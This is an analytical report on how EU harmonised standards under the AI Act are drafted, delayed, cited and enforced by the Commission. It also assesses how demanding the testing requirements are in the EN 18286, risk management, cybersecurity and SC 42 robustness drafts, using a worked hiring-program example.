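Copyright is a limited obstacle at this stage because it protects the wording of a standard but not the method. A university can therefore write and publish software that carries out the test, but it may need permission to reproduce long passages or tables alongside it. A small research group may not want to argue with a standards body about how much it can quote.

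Providers can train their systems on published test data. If a hiring program has been trained on the job applications used to test it, its score no longer shows how it treats other applicants. Publishing the test method does not create this problem, so a standard could publish the method with some sample data and have an independent laboratory keep the rest of the data secret. Outsiders could then examine how the test works, although they would have to trust the laboratory to run it properly.

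## What the European Commission can do when a standard is late or weak

JTC 21 can agree on a test and publish it in a standard, but companies gain no presumption of conformity from that standard until the Commission cites it. The Commission therefore has strong influence over weak standards but less over late ones, because it cannot make the committee finish. The Commission can comment on drafts, refuse or restrict citation, rule on formal objections and, as a last resort, write the technical rules itself.

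### Assessing a draft and refusing to cite it

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the European Union's law on standardisation, sets out the Commission's ordinary powers in Articles 10 and 11. The Commission and the standards bodies together assess whether a document complies with the Commission's request. If a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference without delay, and if it does not, the Commission can refuse to publish it.

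Under many product laws, outside specialists called HAS consultants (short for "harmonised standards") assess draft standards for the Commission. *Joint statement Common Specifications*, from the Spanish standards body UNE, reports that on average only 19 per cent of assessed standards had passed as of August 2022. The figure could reflect strict assessors, weak drafts or both, and it does not show how many standards passed later after revision.

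The consumer organisation ANEC wants the Commission to replace the consultants with a permanent multidisciplinary team of its own. *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* argues that the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking standards against EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Such a team would suit AI standards well, because checking them takes engineers to judge whether a robustness test gives repeatable results and lawyers to judge whether a gap in a hiring program's error rates could amount to discrimination.

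Companies can still follow a standard that the Commission refuses to cite, but they don't get the legal benefit. A committee therefore has good reason to make the changes the Commission asks for, as the drafters of the cybersecurity standard did.

The Commission's threat to refuse a weak standard probably becomes less credible as the start of the high-risk duties approaches. If JTC 21 delivered a mediocre accuracy standard a month before that date, the Commission would have to choose between citing it and leaving companies without a standard. Committee members who want a lenient standard could therefore gain from delivering it late.

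### Citing a standard with restrictions

The Commission can also cite a standard but withhold the presumption of conformity from parts of it. It did this in January 2025 for three standards on the cybersecurity of radio equipment, a category that includes phones, connected toys and payment devices. The restrictions in Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138 show how precise this power can be:

- All three standards, EN 18031-1 to EN 18031-3, allowed equipment that a user could operate without setting a password. Equipment that permits this gets no presumption for the requirement concerned.
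- The second standard, on personal data, covers toys and childcare equipment. The Commission withheld the presumption where the access controls do not let a parent or guardian control access.
- The third standard, on fraud, gives several methods for securing software updates. The Commission found that its criteria were not enough for equipment that handles money.

These restrictions affect who assesses the product. A manufacturer may assess the cybersecurity of its own radio equipment only if it applies cited standards in full. If the device lets users skip the password, a notified body must assess it, so most manufacturers will find it cheaper to require a password.

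The radio standards were also late. The cybersecurity duties were due to apply from 1 August 2024, but the Commission postponed them by a year to give the standards bodies more time. The restricted citation came six months before the new date and let the Commission correct the text without sending the whole standard back and risking another postponement.

The Commission could treat an accuracy standard for AI in the same way. Suppose the standard let the provider of the hiring program report only its average accuracy of 90 per cent. The Commission could withhold the presumption of conformity from providers that do not also report accuracy for the worse-served group, which is 74 per cent for this program. Those providers could still assess their own programs, but they would carry the burden of proving conformity.

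A restriction works less well when a standard leaves a test out. It lets the Commission remove the legal benefit of a bad clause, but not add a missing clause or choose a pass mark. Since JTC 21's members can settle a dispute by leaving the metric to the provider, omissions may well be a bigger problem in the AI standards than bad clauses.

### Formal objections

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The objector must give a detailed explanation. The Commission consults national representatives or experts, then decides whether to cite the standard, cite it with restrictions or refuse to cite it. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

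The Commission can act on an objection more easily before it cites a standard than afterwards. Before citation, the committee of member states only advises the Commission. After citation, the committee votes under the EU's examination procedure, in which a qualified majority of states can block the Commission's decision. Governments also have more reason to defend a standard once their companies have built compliance systems around it.

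A country that lost the ballot on a standard can still contest it this way, but it must show that the standard falls short of the Act, not just that another test would be better. This is hard to show when the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Companies, trade unions and consumer groups cannot object formally, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it for them. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, has asked the EU to make the objection procedure smoother.

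### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, sets several conditions. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and at least one of the following must be true:

- None of the European standards bodies accepted the request.
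- They did not deliver the standard by the deadline.
- The standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights.
- The standard does not comply with the request.

There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

CEN and CENELEC missed the 31 August 2025 deadline for all the requested standards, which satisfies the second item on the list. The condition about a reasonable period is more debatable. The drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity have been through public enquiry, so the Commission could hardly say that it doesn't expect to cite them. It would have a stronger case for common specifications on accuracy and robustness, which had no recorded enquiry by early December 2026.

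For high-risk systems, Article 41 covers only the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on those systems. The Commission therefore could not have written its own version of the quality management standard, which supports Article 17 in Section 3. Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, but only after the Commission has requested a standard for them. It has not done so, and therefore cannot yet use Article 41 to require that these models be tested for dangerous capabilities.

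Common specifications put more pressure on companies than standards do. A provider that does not follow a cited standard has to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not follow a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent to the specification. If the Commission specified an accuracy test for hiring software, a provider using a different test would have to compare it with the Commission's.

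Before adopting a common specification, the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, where industry, small firms, civil society and academics have seats and where CEN and CENELEC are permanent members. A committee of member states then votes on the specification, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. National governments thus take over the role that national standards bodies have in JTC 21. When the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specification.

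The Commission has used this kind of power in medicine, where its Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107 sets demanding common specifications for high-risk laboratory tests. A manufacturer of a first-line HIV antibody test must try it on at least 5,000 blood donors, and the test must give a negative result for at least 99.5 per cent of the uninfected donors. The Commission could build on technical specifications the EU had set for such tests since 2002, but it has no comparable record for the accuracy of hiring programs.

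Standards bodies fear that the Commission will use common specifications too readily. The UNE statement calls for strict criteria so that these specifications remain a fallback rather than a parallel system. It also calls for the EU to align them with the rules for machinery. But the machinery rules do not list neglect of fundamental rights as a reason to adopt common specifications. Copying those rules into the AI Act would remove the clearest ground for replacing a finished standard that ignores discrimination.

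A common specification is part of EU law and must be accessible, but ISO or IEC may own the copyright in the most suitable technical text. *Common Specifications*, by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes this question as unresolved. If the Commission had to write new text to avoid the problem, companies might face different tests in Europe than elsewhere.

The EU is also extending the Commission's power to adopt common specifications to other products. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) covers amendments to laws on machinery, batteries, protective equipment and other goods. For gas appliances, the European Parliament describes common specifications as a last resort to address an urgent concern. The Commission could adopt them only until the EU's revised standardisation law enters into force.

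### The decision that cited EN 18286

So far the Commission has cited one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made it applicable on 14 October 2026. The tracker's summary mentions no restriction, but any restriction would appear in the decision, so a company should check the decision before relying on the whole standard.

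The citation took effect three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted the text, whereas submission and citation take 1.2 years on average. The Commission had followed this standard from the start and asked for a new text when the international one did not fit, which probably left less to dispute at the end.

The decision is also relevant to the doubt about whether the presumption can extend to Article 17, which covers quality management. In a recital to its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. It has now acted as though the presumption also covers Article 17, by citing a standard written mainly for that article, but a court could still disagree.

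No cited standard yet covers risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. A company can now be presumed to have documented test procedures as part of its quality system, but not to have a product that performs well enough in the tests. The citation also does not help a provider of biometric systems avoid a notified body, because avoiding one also requires standards or common specifications for the Section 2 requirements.

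### How late standards moved the law

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for products covered by Annex I. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The EU published the final law on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first date.

| | Listed uses (Annex III) | Products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
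| Commission's proposal | Six months after it confirms that support for compliance is available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law as adopted | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 give two reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Standards were delayed, and member states were late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment systems. The late standards were therefore only one cause of the postponement. Finishing them would not have solved the second problem, since a biometric system may need a notified body that no country has yet designated.

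The same law calls for further standards, building on those the Commission has already cited, to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and EU product law. A weak accuracy test in one of these first standards could therefore spread to standards for medical devices and machinery.

The Commission's proposal and the adopted law give companies different reasons to delay agreement on a standard. Suppose the high-risk duties cost a company €50,000 a month. Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed in December 2026 that support was available, the duties would have started in June 2027. If an argument in JTC 21 had delayed the confirmation until March, the duties would have started in September, saving the company €150,000. Delaying confirmation beyond June 2027 would have saved nothing more, because the duties would have started on the same final date anyway.

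The Commission could have limited this incentive. Under its proposal, common specifications or its own guidelines could also count as support for compliance, so it could have started the countdown to the duties without a finished standard. But guidelines give no presumption of conformity, and companies would have complained that the duties were starting before they had the standards.

The duties start on a fixed date, 2 December 2027, whether or not the accuracy standard is ready. Stalling in the committee therefore helps the company only if it might lead the EU to postpone the duties again.

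That prospect could still matter. Suppose another year's postponement would save the company €600,000, while starting without a standard would cost it €200,000 in extra testing and legal advice. If a missing standard leads to a postponement with probability p, stalling pays when

600,000 × p > 200,000 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 25 per cent. The EU has already moved its dates for late standards under both the AI Act and the radio-equipment rules, so a company could reasonably think the chance is that high. The fixed dates are the better rule for discouraging delay, but only if companies believe them.

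Fixed dates make it more likely that the duties will begin before the accuracy and robustness standards exist, and different providers may then use very different tests. The Commission's proposal had the same weakness after December 2027, because its final date did not depend on standards either.

### The proposal to revise the standardisation rules

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a reform of the EU standardisation framework that covers all products, not just AI. At a hearing in March, Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, had called the revision a core part of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic plan (EESC, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework*, 2026).

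EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main changes:

- The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.
- Companies could use interim outputs to support conformity while a full standard is still in preparation.
- Other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, and the EU could make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere.
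- Common specifications would have a clearer role as a targeted fallback.

The Commission estimates that these measures together would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Citing every standard as quickly as EN 18286 would save only about one of those two years. The rest would have to come from faster requests or drafting. In *Shaping the Future* (2025), CEN and CENELEC had already asked the Commission to match their own efforts with faster citation.

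Clearer deadlines will change little unless missing them has consequences. Orgalim asked the EU not to penalise delays in drafting. A fine on CEN and CENELEC would be a poor remedy, because it would penalise organisations that depend on unpaid experts and would not affect a company that was withholding its agreement.

Interim outputs could give members less reason to block a standard. If JTC 21 agreed on how to measure a hiring program's accuracy but not on a pass mark, companies could start using the agreed part. But if an interim output gave a full presumption of conformity, members who opposed a pass mark could accept the interim text and then block the full standard.

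Opening the standardisation system to other organisations would give the Commission an alternative to JTC 21. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek organisation for open technologies, reports that the Commission could send requests directly to organisations it designates. Companies vote as members in some of these organisations, but not in JTC 21. A company that expected to lose in JTC 21 might press the Commission to send the request to an organisation more likely to support its position.

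According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, the proposal would also require standards organisations to publish a list of the stakeholders who help develop each standard. If the list included employers, it would address one of the main complaints about JTC 21, but it still would not show who proposed or opposed a particular test.

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but fear that several parts of the Commission's proposal would weaken the system. They want it strengthened, not fragmented, according to the summary of their statement in Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). They have an interest in keeping rivals out, but their concern is reasonable because experts are scarce and every extra forum would need some of them.

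SMEunited, an association of small and medium-sized businesses, says in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks reducing their role to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December it joined two other groups in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

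Supporters of open-source software are more positive. Adach of OpenForum Europe expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ also welcomes the proposal but notes that the proposed procedure for common specifications differs from the one in Omnibus IV. It wants the Commission to follow a single approach and keep common specifications as a last resort.

The Parliament and the Council have only begun to examine the proposal. The current AI standardisation request expires in February 2027 and the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027, so the reform will probably come too late for the first set of AI standards. It could matter more for their revisions and for any later standard on general-purpose models.

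### Whether a fallback speeds up agreement

A credible fallback can help a committee agree sooner, but it can also lead both sides to wait for the Commission. In the earlier example, the winner of a dispute over two tests gets twice as much as the loser, say €200,000 and €100,000. Suppose the Commission will choose one of the tests in a year if the committee has not agreed, and that a year's delay reduces every payoff by a tenth.

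A company that concedes now gets €100,000. If it waits and has a probability p of winning at the Commission, it can expect

0.9 × (100,000 + 100,000 × p)

This exceeds €100,000 when p is above 11 per cent, so a company needs only a small chance of persuading the Commission to keep holding out. If the winner would get only a quarter more than the loser, the company would need a chance of at least 44 per cent. A fallback that picks one side's test therefore works least well in high-stakes disputes, where committees need it most.

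The result changes if neither company likes what the Commission would write. Suppose officials would adopt a third test that is worth €80,000 to each company. A year's delay would reduce that value to €72,000, so each would rather concede now. The Commission's most effective threat is therefore a text that all the companies want to avoid, perhaps because it is stricter than either of their proposals. A consumer group might prefer that text and hope the committee fails, but it has no vote to block a standard.

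The experience with the AI Act does not settle whether the threat of common specifications makes standards bodies work faster. The Commission could have begun to argue for such specifications once the August 2025 deadline passed, and CEN and CENELEC adopted their acceleration package six weeks later. The threat may have prompted them, but the high-risk duties were by then less than a year away, which was reason enough to hurry. In November the Commission proposed postponing those duties instead, which can only have made the threat less credible.

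The Commission may also lack the experts to carry out the threat. Its officials have attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical experts, and the Commission would need many of the same people to write an accuracy test itself.

If the contest moved to the Commission, large companies would keep many of their advantages, because they can afford to lobby its officials and 27 national governments. But the process would be easier to follow, because the Commission normally publishes draft implementing acts for comment and people have a legal right to request its documents. A charity could comment on a draft without first getting a seat on a national standards committee.

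The Commission could make its threat more believable by publishing a draft common specification well before the deadline. Each side in JTC 21 would then know what it would get if the committee failed to agree. If the draft required separate results for each group of job applicants, opponents of that test would gain little by delaying, and its supporters would have no reason to compromise. The committee might agree quickly, but the Commission would in effect have chosen the test.

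## How demanding the written evaluation requirements are

The standards that JTC 21 has published or sent to enquiry so far require providers to plan, run and document tests, which takes real work, but they mostly let each provider choose the test and the pass mark. A common specification could instead prescribe a single test and a single pass mark.

### A scale of rigour

Standards that require testing can differ widely in what they require. The table orders requirements roughly from weak to strong, using as an example a test of whether a hiring program can handle unusual CV layouts.

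| Requirement | What the provider must do | What the provider still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to document | Record the tests it ran and their results | Whether to test layouts at all |
| Duty to choose and justify a test | Choose a layout test and a limit, and give reasons for both | The test, the data and the limit |
| Prescribed test method | Change the layout in a stated way and count the decisions that change | The limit |
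| Performance threshold | Show that no more than 5 per cent of decisions change | How to build a program that passes |
| Independent check | Let an outsider run or review the test | Depends on the other requirements |

Requirements to provide documentation, choose a test or follow a prescribed method are all process requirements, because none of them specifies the result a product must achieve. A requirement for an independent check concerns who does the testing, so a standard can combine it with any of the others. The order is only a rough guide to how demanding the requirements are, since meeting a threshold that every product already meets is easier than choosing a difficult test and justifying the choice.

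How demanding a clause is also depends on its verb. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. A provider can ignore every recommendation and still claim to follow the standard.

### What EN 18286 requires

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, is the fullest public text on testing. The published standard may differ in places.

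Under the draft, a provider must write test plans and procedures that suit the system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. These must include test methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The tests must follow best practice, and the provider must state the test conditions so that others can reproduce them.

The provider must also validate the system, which means checking that the requirements it set are adequate for the intended purpose. It must do this before sale, decide how often to repeat it, and use the results to evaluate the risks.

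The draft requires each provider to choose and justify a test. This demands more than documentation. For example, a provider that sets a limit of 5 per cent and measures 7 per cent has failed its own test, and the result stays in its files, where an authority can find it. But the draft names no metric, dataset or figure, so each provider sets its own pass mark.

The draft refers readers to the trustworthiness framework for "further information" on testing accuracy, so no one is required to use the framework. A provider can instead rely on another standard or its own technical solution if it documents objective evidence that the system meets the Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC give the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own approach from a detailed risk assessment.

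The draft's wording on consultation is also weak. One clause says only that the provider "should consider" consulting interested parties, so the maker of a hiring program could follow the standard without speaking to any workers. Yet the example illustrating that clause calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to recruit or manage them.

The draft does not require an outsider to repeat or review the tests. It mentions internal and external audits only in a list of information that a management review should include. Where a notified body must carry out an independent check, that requirement comes from the AI Act, not the draft.

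### The drafts on risk, cybersecurity, accuracy and bias

CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft takes a similar approach. According to its scope, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers need criteria for each risk that remains after their safeguards and for all the remaining risks together. An annex discusses the evidence that can support these criteria.

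The maker of the hiring program might therefore decide that wrongly rejecting 3 per cent of qualified applicants is acceptable. It would need evidence for that figure, but a competitor with different evidence could choose 8 per cent.

The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft includes a clause on testing, which covers test plans, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The clause takes up about three of the document's roughly 70 pages, and the free sample ends before it. The German edition was open for comment until 11 November 2026 and costs from €173.40.

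The cybersecurity draft appears more specific. For data poisoning, for example, it has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. The contents list, which iTeh Standards reproduces, also names several kinds of test:

- tests of resistance to poisoned training data
- adversarial tests, with a clause on how much the attacker is assumed to know
- tests for leaks of confidential information
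- tests that try to exploit the model or algorithm
- combined tests and red-team tests.

A provider that follows this draft would find it harder to overlook a whole class of attack. But the verification and testing clause is only about four pages long, and the part on acceptance criteria takes up no more than one page. That leaves little room for detailed procedures or a separate threshold for each attack.

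According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard adequately achieves its goal. The introduction lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. On this evidence, the draft prescribes the subjects to test and requires providers to choose and justify the tests.

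The published descriptions of the accuracy and robustness projects are brief. These standards will cover every sector, so they are unlikely to set a fixed pass mark, but they could still prescribe a method. The EN 18286 enquiry draft says the framework provides "specific technical methods" that companies can use to meet the Act's requirements.

The bias standard's working title includes the words "concepts, measures and requirements". According to CEN-CENELEC, the dataset standard will make parts of the bias standard binding so that providers can meet the Act's duties to find and reduce bias in data. It is unclear from that description whether a provider must report a gap such as the one between the hiring program's 94 and 74 per cent, or only explain how it looked for one.

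### The international testing documents

SC 42's draft on neural networks is more detailed about method. ISO/IEC (2025) describe several statistical ways to test robustness, which they define as a system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances:

- **Performance drop.** The tester measures performance in normal and in unusual conditions and subtracts one from the other.
- **Direct test.** The tester makes a known change to many inputs, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and counts how often the system responds wrongly.
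- **Failure probability.** The tester estimates how likely the system is to break a robustness requirement, including in rare cases, and compares this with a critical probability.
- **Comparison of models.** Two further methods study the mathematical structure of a model's data or outputs. ISO/IEC recommend using them only to compare models, not to decide whether one is robust enough.

For the first three methods, the organisation must set a threshold before the assessment and justify its choice. The threshold must be based on the system's task and use, and on existing knowledge and good practice. The system counts as robust in that respect if the measured drop, failure rate or probability is below the threshold.

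Setting the threshold beforehand stops a company from measuring a 9-point drop and then declaring that 10 was the limit. But the company still has some leeway. If it sets no threshold when it first plans the system, it must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". By then it knows how well the system works in normal conditions and may have a good idea of the drop to expect.

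Other clauses are stricter than those in the EN 18286 draft. The organisation must test disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. It must use data that represent the conditions of use, and it must regularly repeat the assessment after deployment with the same thresholds.

One of ISO/IEC's examples applies to the hiring program. If a speech recognition system works differently for men and women, its overall performance changes when the mix of speakers changes, which ISO/IEC treats as a robustness concern. The hiring program is 90 per cent accurate when 800 of 1,000 applicants come from the better-served group. With 500 from each group, its accuracy would fall to 84 per cent, even though it had become no worse for either group. This 6-point drop would exceed a threshold of 5 points but not one of 10.

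To choose performance metrics, the draft relies on ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers classification (sorting inputs into categories) and some other tasks. A companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of samples. It describes a methodology for selecting, applying and managing these methods, so it also leaves much of the choice to the user.

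In November 2025, SC 42 added an overview, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), to its more general series on AI testing. Following the overview or the part on red teaming gives a company a presumption of conformity only if a cited European standard incorporates that document.

The table places the texts on the scale. The entries for drafts with only brief public descriptions are provisional.

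| Text | What the provider must do | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, enquiry draft | Write test plans with its own acceptance limits | Choose and justify a test |
| Risk management draft | Set and support its own criteria for acceptable risk | Choose and justify a test |
| Cybersecurity draft | Consider a list of attacks and kinds of test | Choose and justify, with some prescribed content |
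| Accuracy and robustness projects | Follow requirements written for all sectors | Probably choose and justify |
| Bias project | Follow requirements for managing bias | Unclear |
| SC 42 draft on neural networks | Use a described method and set a threshold beforehand | Partly prescribed method |

### One robustness test under two kinds of rule

Suppose the provider of the hiring program reformats 1,000 CVs from one column to two without changing a word. The program should make the same decisions as before, but it changes 40 of them (4 per cent). The changes affect 20 of the 800 applicants from one group (2.5 per cent) and 20 of the 200 from the other (10 per cent).

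Under a process requirement like those in the EN 18286 and SC 42 drafts, the provider would

1. describe the applications the program should handle, such as CVs in English uploaded as PDF files
2. decide which disturbances to test, such as new layouts or spelling mistakes
3. choose the test data and the measure, here the share of decisions that change
4. set a limit and write down its reasons
5. run the test, record the result and fix the program if it fails
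6. decide how often to repeat the test.

The program passes if the provider chooses a limit of 5 per cent for all applicants together. The provider could also have tested only spelling mistakes, if these changed fewer decisions. An authority could later challenge the provider's reasons, but it would have to show that they were inadequate under a standard that leaves these choices to the provider.

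If the standard itself specifies the two-column layout and sets the limit at 5 per cent, the result also depends on whether the rule requires statistical confidence and whether it applies to each group.

| Rule | Measured result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own limit: 5% of all applicants | 4% | Pass |
| Fixed limit: 5% of all applicants, with 95% confidence | 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 5.2% | Fail |
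| The same rule, with 2,000 CVs and the same share of changes | 4%, and the true rate could be as high as 4.9% | Pass |
| Fixed limit: 5% of each group | 2.5% and 10% | Fail |

If the rule requires confidence, the provider can pass by collecting more data, but if the limit applies to each group, more data would probably not help. The provider would then have to find out why the new layout affects one group so much more. Perhaps people in that group more often list foreign qualifications, which the program loses when the text moves to another column.

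Thresholds have weaknesses too. A program that rejected everybody would pass this test because its decisions would never change, so a robustness threshold works only together with an accuracy requirement. A provider could also train its program on the named layout and neglect all the others. The test would also be pointless for an employer that accepts applications only through a web form.

### What the Joint Research Centre asked for

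In 2024, the Joint Research Centre listed six characteristics it expected of the AI Act standards. The standards should focus on risks to people, apply to products, not only organisations, contain clear and sufficiently prescriptive requirements, work across sectors, reflect the state of the art, and fit together.

The Centre said that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system, and that their main purpose should be to make sure the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". It therefore wanted a demanding version of the duty to choose and justify a test, with the standard explaining how to choose, rather than a set threshold for every system.

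By that measure, the EN 18286 draft is of limited help. It requires an acceptance limit but gives little guidance on how to set one, except that it should fit the intended purpose and follow best practice. Such criteria belong more naturally in the accuracy standard, which might, for example, require a provider to consider whom each kind of error harms, or to compare its program with the human recruiters it replaces.

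The risk management draft comes closer to the Centre's description. The Centre accepted that a standard need not prescribe specific safeguards for every system, but wanted clear requirements on both processes and outcomes. The draft's rules on objective criteria and evidence address the process, but they let the provider define the acceptable outcome.

To reflect the state of the art, the Centre wanted the standards to cover high-risk systems built on general-purpose models. The cybersecurity draft defines prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides or enters instructions that make an AI system misbehave. It also has a clause on threats to generative models, but the clause is only about a page long.

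The standards do not yet refer to one another consistently. The EN 18286 enquiry draft referred to Part 2 of the trustworthiness framework for accuracy tests, but Part 2 now covers transparency. The same draft cited the conformity assessment standard under the dataset standard's number. The risk management draft of May 2026 makes Part 1 binding under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although iTeh Standards lists the version sent to enquiry that month as covering only logging. JTC 21 can easily correct such references, but a provider using the May drafts together would not have found the human oversight requirements in Part 1, where the risk management draft placed them.

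### Whether general standards are too vague

*Lost in Vagueness* criticizes general robustness requirements most sharply. It argues that when a standard does not specify what must stay stable, and under which disturbances, providers have to interpret a great deal themselves and can make arbitrary choices.

According to the paper, the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. The use affects which errors matter most. A video filter for children should rarely let a harmful film through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. The owner of a system that detects shoplifters may also prefer investigating false alarms to missing a theft. The data affect which disturbances are realistic, such as blur in images or spelling mistakes in text. Different kinds of model also have different weaknesses.

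The paper proposes layers of general and specific standards, along with a shared repository of benchmarks, good practices and lessons from regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision. Providers could suggest methods for the repository, so new guidance could appear before the next edition of a standard.

Bisconti and Galisai also recommend layers, but they are more sympathetic to general standards. They argue that a general standard should define families of tests and leave "hooks" where a sector can insert its own targets, because it cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector. They say a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A profile for medical triage, for instance, could use the general tests and add minimum rates for detecting sick patients and clearing healthy ones.

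Bisconti has inside knowledge of the subject and probably some stake in it. StandICT.eu lists a Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, apparently the same person, as a chair involved in the transparency part of the trustworthiness framework. People who help write general standards have a reason to defend them, though that does not weaken the technical argument.

Both proposals would need time and experts. If work on a hiring profile had begun in December 2026 and gone at the average pace for harmonised European standards, drafting alone would have lasted until early 2030, more than two years after the duties for hiring systems begin. The repository could be quicker, but the Commission reviews a particular text before citing it, so a method that a provider added later would probably give no presumption of conformity until the Commission had reviewed that too. Someone would also have to decide which methods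 to accept into the repository, which could revive JTC 21's disputes over its drafts.

### Does consensus explain the process requirements?

Consensus probably pushes committees towards process requirements. Thirty countries can all agree that a provider must choose a suitable metric, even if they would choose different ones. But a fixed limit, such as 5 per cent, gives every country whose companies might fail it a reason to object.

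Companies with varied products have another reason to prefer process requirements. A firm that sells systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical imaging can run one testing procedure for all three, whereas thresholds might force it to redesign each product. But a company with one excellent hiring program might welcome a threshold that its rivals cannot meet.

But several other factors could explain the same outcome, most directly the law itself. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires test procedures but doesn't set how accurate a system must be. Even a committee in full agreement would probably have written a process standard for that article. Article 9 likewise leaves it to someone else to judge what remaining risk is acceptable.

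The breadth of the standards also matters. According to BSI's entry for the original risk management proposal, the standard would mirror at least Article 9 and complement the existing practices of particular industries. Under an early proposal for the trustworthiness framework, which BSI also published, sectors could "adopt or adapt the criteria and controls" from a single scheme. The committee planned a general framework before its members began to argue over individual clauses. The need for consensus may still have influenced that plan, since a proposer who needs the support of many countries has a reason to keep the proposal broad.

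Test methods are also immature. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and that a small change in a dataset can sharply lower performance. If two laboratories test the hiring program and get error rates of 4 and 6 per cent, it is unclear whether the program meets a 5 per cent threshold. A fixed benchmark also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train on it and new kinds of attack appear while the committee is still revising the text.

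These technical reasons explain the absence of thresholds better than they explain the absence of other demanding rules. Bisconti and Galisai list several requirements that a general standard could contain without fixing a pass mark:

- reporting safety-related results with confidence intervals, which show the range in which the true value probably lies
- measuring how much results vary between runs and between computers
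- giving outsiders a test environment in which they can repeat the evaluation
- having a team independent of the developers carry out adversarial tests.

The same list could also include a duty to report results for each affected group. None of these rules depends on the sector, and most use established statistics or ordinary testing practice. If the accuracy and robustness standards include these rules but set no thresholds, technical limits would be enough to explain the missing thresholds. If the standards omit the rules as well, disagreement, cost or a shortage of drafting time would become more likely explanations.

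Consensus may make vague requirements more likely, but experts can also write them without it, as they did in parts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### Changes between drafts

There is no public example of a strict test being dropped from a draft after a threatened negative vote, which would be the best evidence that consensus procedures weaken evaluation requirements. A review by the Commission did lead the drafters to change much of the cybersecurity standard, but the earlier working draft was confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests became stricter. None of the other documented changes can be traced to a voting rule, a deadline or a chair's decision.

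The scope of EN 18286 changed between enquiry and approval, with very little effect on testing. The draft covered the "maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, while iTeh Standards' entry for the approved text mentions only maintenance. The new scope also says that the standard is primarily for providers of high-risk systems and is not specific to any sector.

The plans for accuracy and robustness changed more. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) described the November 2024 working draft as containing "high-level horizontal requirements". DIN's entry for the project that began in May 2025 used the same phrase and added a method for adapting the requirements to particular users, domains or applications. StandICT.eu's description of the separate accuracy standard mentions neither high-level horizontal requirements nor a method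 for adapting them.

Dropping "high-level" from the description could mean that the accuracy standard will be more specific. The description also drops the method of adaptation, so the maker of a hiring program may get less help applying the standard. Or someone may just have shortened the description when the committee split the project.

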